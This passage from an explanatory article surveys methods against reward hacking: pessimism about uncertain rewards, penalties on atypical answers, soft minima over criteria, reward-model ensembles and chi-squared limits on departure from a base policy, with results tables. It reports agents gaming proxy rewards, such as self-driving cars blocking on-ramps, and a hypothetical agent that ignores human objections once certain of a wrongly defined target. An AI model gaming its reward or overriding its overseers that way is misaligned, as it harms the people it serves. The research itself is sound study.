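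Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR as an alternative when the reward distribution has heavy tails. The agent would compute it across the plausible rewards for a single option, and at α = 0.1 this would also give the exploit a value of −10. CVaR can therefore leave the mistake or correct it, depending on whether the agent applies it to chance outcomes or to its uncertainty about the reward.

An agent can represent its uncertainty without being cautious. Hahami and colleagues show that one standard Bayesian derivation leads to the same formula with both minus signs removed, so uncertainty raises an option's score. Even the pessimistic version depends on how accurate its uncertainty estimate is. With the commonly used five reward models, the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%.

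### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Best-of-n selection is a simple setting for testing this kind of caution. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalize atypical answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike those in its training data, so its error measures how atypical an answer is. The method subtracts a multiple of this error from each answer's reward and keeps the answer with the highest result.

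A language model with 3 billion parameters generated the answers. The researchers trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then tested it on other GSM8K problems, the harder problems in MATH-500 and the varied reasoning tasks in BigBench-Hard. The table gives the percentage of correct choices at the best number of candidates and at 512, the largest number tested.

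| Test | Reward only, best | Reward only, 512 | Reward and penalty, best | Reward and penalty, 512 | Penalty only, best | Penalty only, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. In one example, a long answer to a problem about laundry halved the wrong person's load and ignored the required format. The reward model ranked it near the top of 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it to 996th.

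On the other two tests, however, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best. So much of the benefit seems to come from staying close to ordinary answers rather than from detecting the reward model's errors. Favoring familiar answers would not screen out an exploit that looked like an ordinary answer.

### A soft minimum over several reward signals

Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, apply a similar idea to training with several reward signals. Their language models answered medical questions, and another model judged each answer against 5 to 17 yes-or-no criteria. Averaging the criteria lets a very good result on one make up for failure on another. RVPO (Reward-Variance Policy Optimization) replaces the average with a soft minimum:

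−(1/k) · ln( average of exp(−kZ) )

Here Z is an answer's score on one criterion, measured in standard deviations from the mean of 16 answers to the same question. Hahami and colleagues use the same formula, with 1/β in place of k. An answer that scores 2 on one criterion and −2 on another has the same average as an answer that scores 0 on both. At k = 2, the first answer's soft minimum is −1.65 and the second's is 0.

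The researchers raised k from 0.5 to 2 during training and tested the models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical questions with detailed scoring rubrics. The table gives the average scores over five training runs, at each run's best point and at the end of training.

| Parameters | Average, best | Average, end | Soft minimum, best | Soft minimum, end | Lowest criterion, best | Lowest criterion, end |
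|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.178 | 0.111 | 0.180 | 0.154 | 0.180 | 0.136 |
| 7 billion | 0.192 | 0.022 | 0.214 | 0.152 | 0.190 | 0.041 |
| 14 billion | 0.207 | 0.042 | 0.254 | 0.217 | 0.243 | 0.157 |

The soft minimum mainly reduced the decline late in training. The results at 3 and 14 billion parameters are the fairer test, because Montero and colleagues chose the schedule for k using HealthBench results at 7 billion. At 7 billion, a simpler method in which the judge gave each answer one overall score ended slightly higher than the soft minimum, at 0.160.

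RVPO isn't pessimism in the strict sense, because its criteria measure different requirements rather than providing separate estimates of the same reward. It can stop an exploit that satisfies some criteria and fails others, but not one that the judge wrongly scores highly on all of them.

Risk aversion can also respond to low scores that are only errors. In a separate test, Montero and colleagues flipped the judge's verdicts on the model's weakest criterion with probability one half, so the verdicts carried no information. Training on the lowest criterion alone then gave that criterion about 2.1 times an equal share of the weight, compared with 1.2 times under the soft minimum. They found no measurable effect on HealthBench scores, but the flips were independent of the answers' content, so the model had no pattern in the errors to exploit.

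### Errors that the agent is confident about

Pessimism about the reward can correct an error only where the agent is uncertain about the reward. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) explicitly assumes that the expected size of the reward error is at most some increasing function of the measured uncertainty. Arbital objects that a wide search will find the options for which such an assumption fails. This is Goodhart's Curse again, because penalizing uncertainty removes only the errors the agent suspects.

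The agent may have underestimated its uncertainty about some options, or it may fully understand a target that the designers defined wrongly. Arbital predicts that this second problem will get worse as AI systems improve. Suppose the designers define human values by what human brains want. An early system knows little about brains, so it treats people's objections as evidence about its target and avoids drastic actions. A later system scans a brain and learns that, under the definition, the best action is to give people heroin. Because it is now certain about its target, risk aversion no longer restrains it, and people's objections give it no new information.

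Experiments with groups of reward models support the first part of the objection, that confident errors survive. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, five fine-tuned from each of five pretraining runs. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary data. Yet on summarization and dialogue, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Combining five models reduced reward hacking, especially if they came from different pretraining runs, but didn't eliminate it. For example, assistants still overused formulaic answer formats because all the reward models made similar errors.

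Adding more models of the same kind can't reveal an error they all share. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. If we raise an answer's true quality by any amount and lower every judge's error by the same amount, all the scores stay the same. The scores therefore can't distinguish a good answer from one that every judge overrates equally. If judges who shared all their errors scored the hundred equally good policies from the earlier example, a penalty on disagreement would not reduce the winner's overestimate.

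In one of their tests, averaging four judges reduced the error only about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would. In another, five judges scored 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K problems. Choosing the answer with the highest average score found a correct answer slightly more often than using one judge, but choosing by the lowest of the five scores was not reliably better than choosing by the average. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so this test could have missed a moderate benefit.

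Yu and colleagues' results offer a small-scale parallel to the second part of the objection, that protection fades as uncertainty falls. They tried more elaborate predictor networks, which matched the reward model's features more closely. With the most candidates, these networks led to 78% to 80% correct choices on GSM8K, compared with 81% to 82% for the simpler ones. They think the elaborate networks had also learned to predict the features of unusual answers, so they no longer flagged those answers. The measured uncertainty was lower, although the reward model was no more accurate.

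One response is to make the agent far more uncertain than the evidence seems to justify. Arbital warns that such an agent might never act. Its programmers might then switch off the caution in cases that looked safe, and the agent's search would exploit any error in how they had defined those cases.

### Limiting departure from known behaviour

An agent can also be cautious without estimating where the proxy is wrong, by staying close to behaviour for which the designer has reason to trust the proxy's score. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves a bound on how far the proxy and the true objective can diverge when the agent does this.

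They measure distance with the χ² divergence (chi-squared divergence), which is the average factor by which a new policy has made its own behaviour more likely, minus one. It covers the situations that a policy reaches as well as its actions, since a small change in action can lead to very different situations. Suppose we measure U and V in standard deviations from their means under the base policy, where their correlation is r. We can then write

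U = rV + √(1 − r²) · e

where e has mean zero and variance one, and is uncorrelated with V under the base policy. A new policy can change the mean of e, but by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it can't raise it above √χ². If r is positive, it follows that under the new policy

E[V] ≥ ( E[U] − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ) / r

Suppose the courier firm's base policy is honest delivery, except that drivers scan at the depot one time in a thousand. With the values in the table of plans, r is about 0.89. Always scanning at the depot raises the mean of U by 6.8 standard deviations, but χ² is 999 and the penalty is 14.2. The bound guarantees only that V falls by no more than 8.2 standard deviations, and V actually falls by 7.8. A policy under which every delivery scores 5 raises U by 0.32, but its penalty is 0.15, so V must rise by at least 0.19, and it actually rises by 0.33. An agent that maximized the bound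 would therefore reject always scanning at the depot and accept the policy that improves V.

This protection works only if the exploit is rare under the base policy. If drivers scanned at the depot 5% of the time, the correlation would be −0.47 and the bound wouldn't apply.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five simulated settings. In the traffic setting, the agent controls a few self-driving cars, and its proxy is the average speed of all vehicles. Without the penalty, its cars block the on-ramps, which speeds up the highway but leaves the drivers behind them stuck. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better), in thousands for traffic and glucose control. In the language model setting, a larger reward model stands in for the true objective.

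| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

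In every setting, optimizing the proxy without a penalty did worse than the base policy, and optimizing it with the χ² penalty did better. These results somewhat overstate the penalty's benefit, because the researchers report results for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a real designer couldn't observe. The bound doesn't guarantee an improvement either, since its right-hand side may be negative for every policy except the base policy.

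The penalty is closely related to pessimism about the reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, let an adversary choose the true reward from all those that have correlation r with the proxy under the base policy. In the units used above, the worst case for a given policy is

r · E[U] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E[U]²)

So an agent that prepares for the worst reward in this set will also stay close to the base policy. This partly answers Arbital's objection, because the caution depends on r and on the distance from known behaviour, not on the agent's confidence, so it doesn't fade as the agent learns more about its target.

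The limit is only as reliable as the measurement of distance. Arbital recommends research on such conservative strategies, but warns that a search would probably exploit any flaw in how designers define the boundary. Liu, Sun and Zheng found an example in the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, which estimates the χ² divergence with a neural network. The network had too little training, so agents still visited situations that the base policy rarely or never reached. Training it more thoroughly reduced these visits.

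There is a more basic difficulty if the base policy is a learned imitation of trusted people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out that in a new situation, an ideal imitator can't rule out actions the people would never take, so it gives those actions some probability. An agent can then choose such an action without moving far from the imitator. They prove that after a simple event that has never happened before, some policy gets nearly the highest possible proxy score while its KL divergence from the imitator is at most roughly the length of a short program. More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before can still occur.

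Staying close to known behaviour also means giving up some of the best policies. Training with the χ² penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose settings, but only 11% in the pandemic setting. Yu and colleagues similarly consider limits on the overall distribution of answers too conservative, because such limits penalize unusual good answers as much as unusual bad ones.

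Designers who know more about the true reward can reduce this drawback. Liu, Sun and Zheng also tried a version in which the adversary could change only the weights on a list of known features, such as speed and acceleration in traffic. This version did better against the worst reward built from those features, but its advantage shrank when the test used features missing from the list.

Cohen and colleagues propose a different base policy, an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain. In theory, the imitator avoids giving probability to actions that the trusted people would never take. The ideal version requires more computation than any real system could perform, and they had no practical approximation to test.
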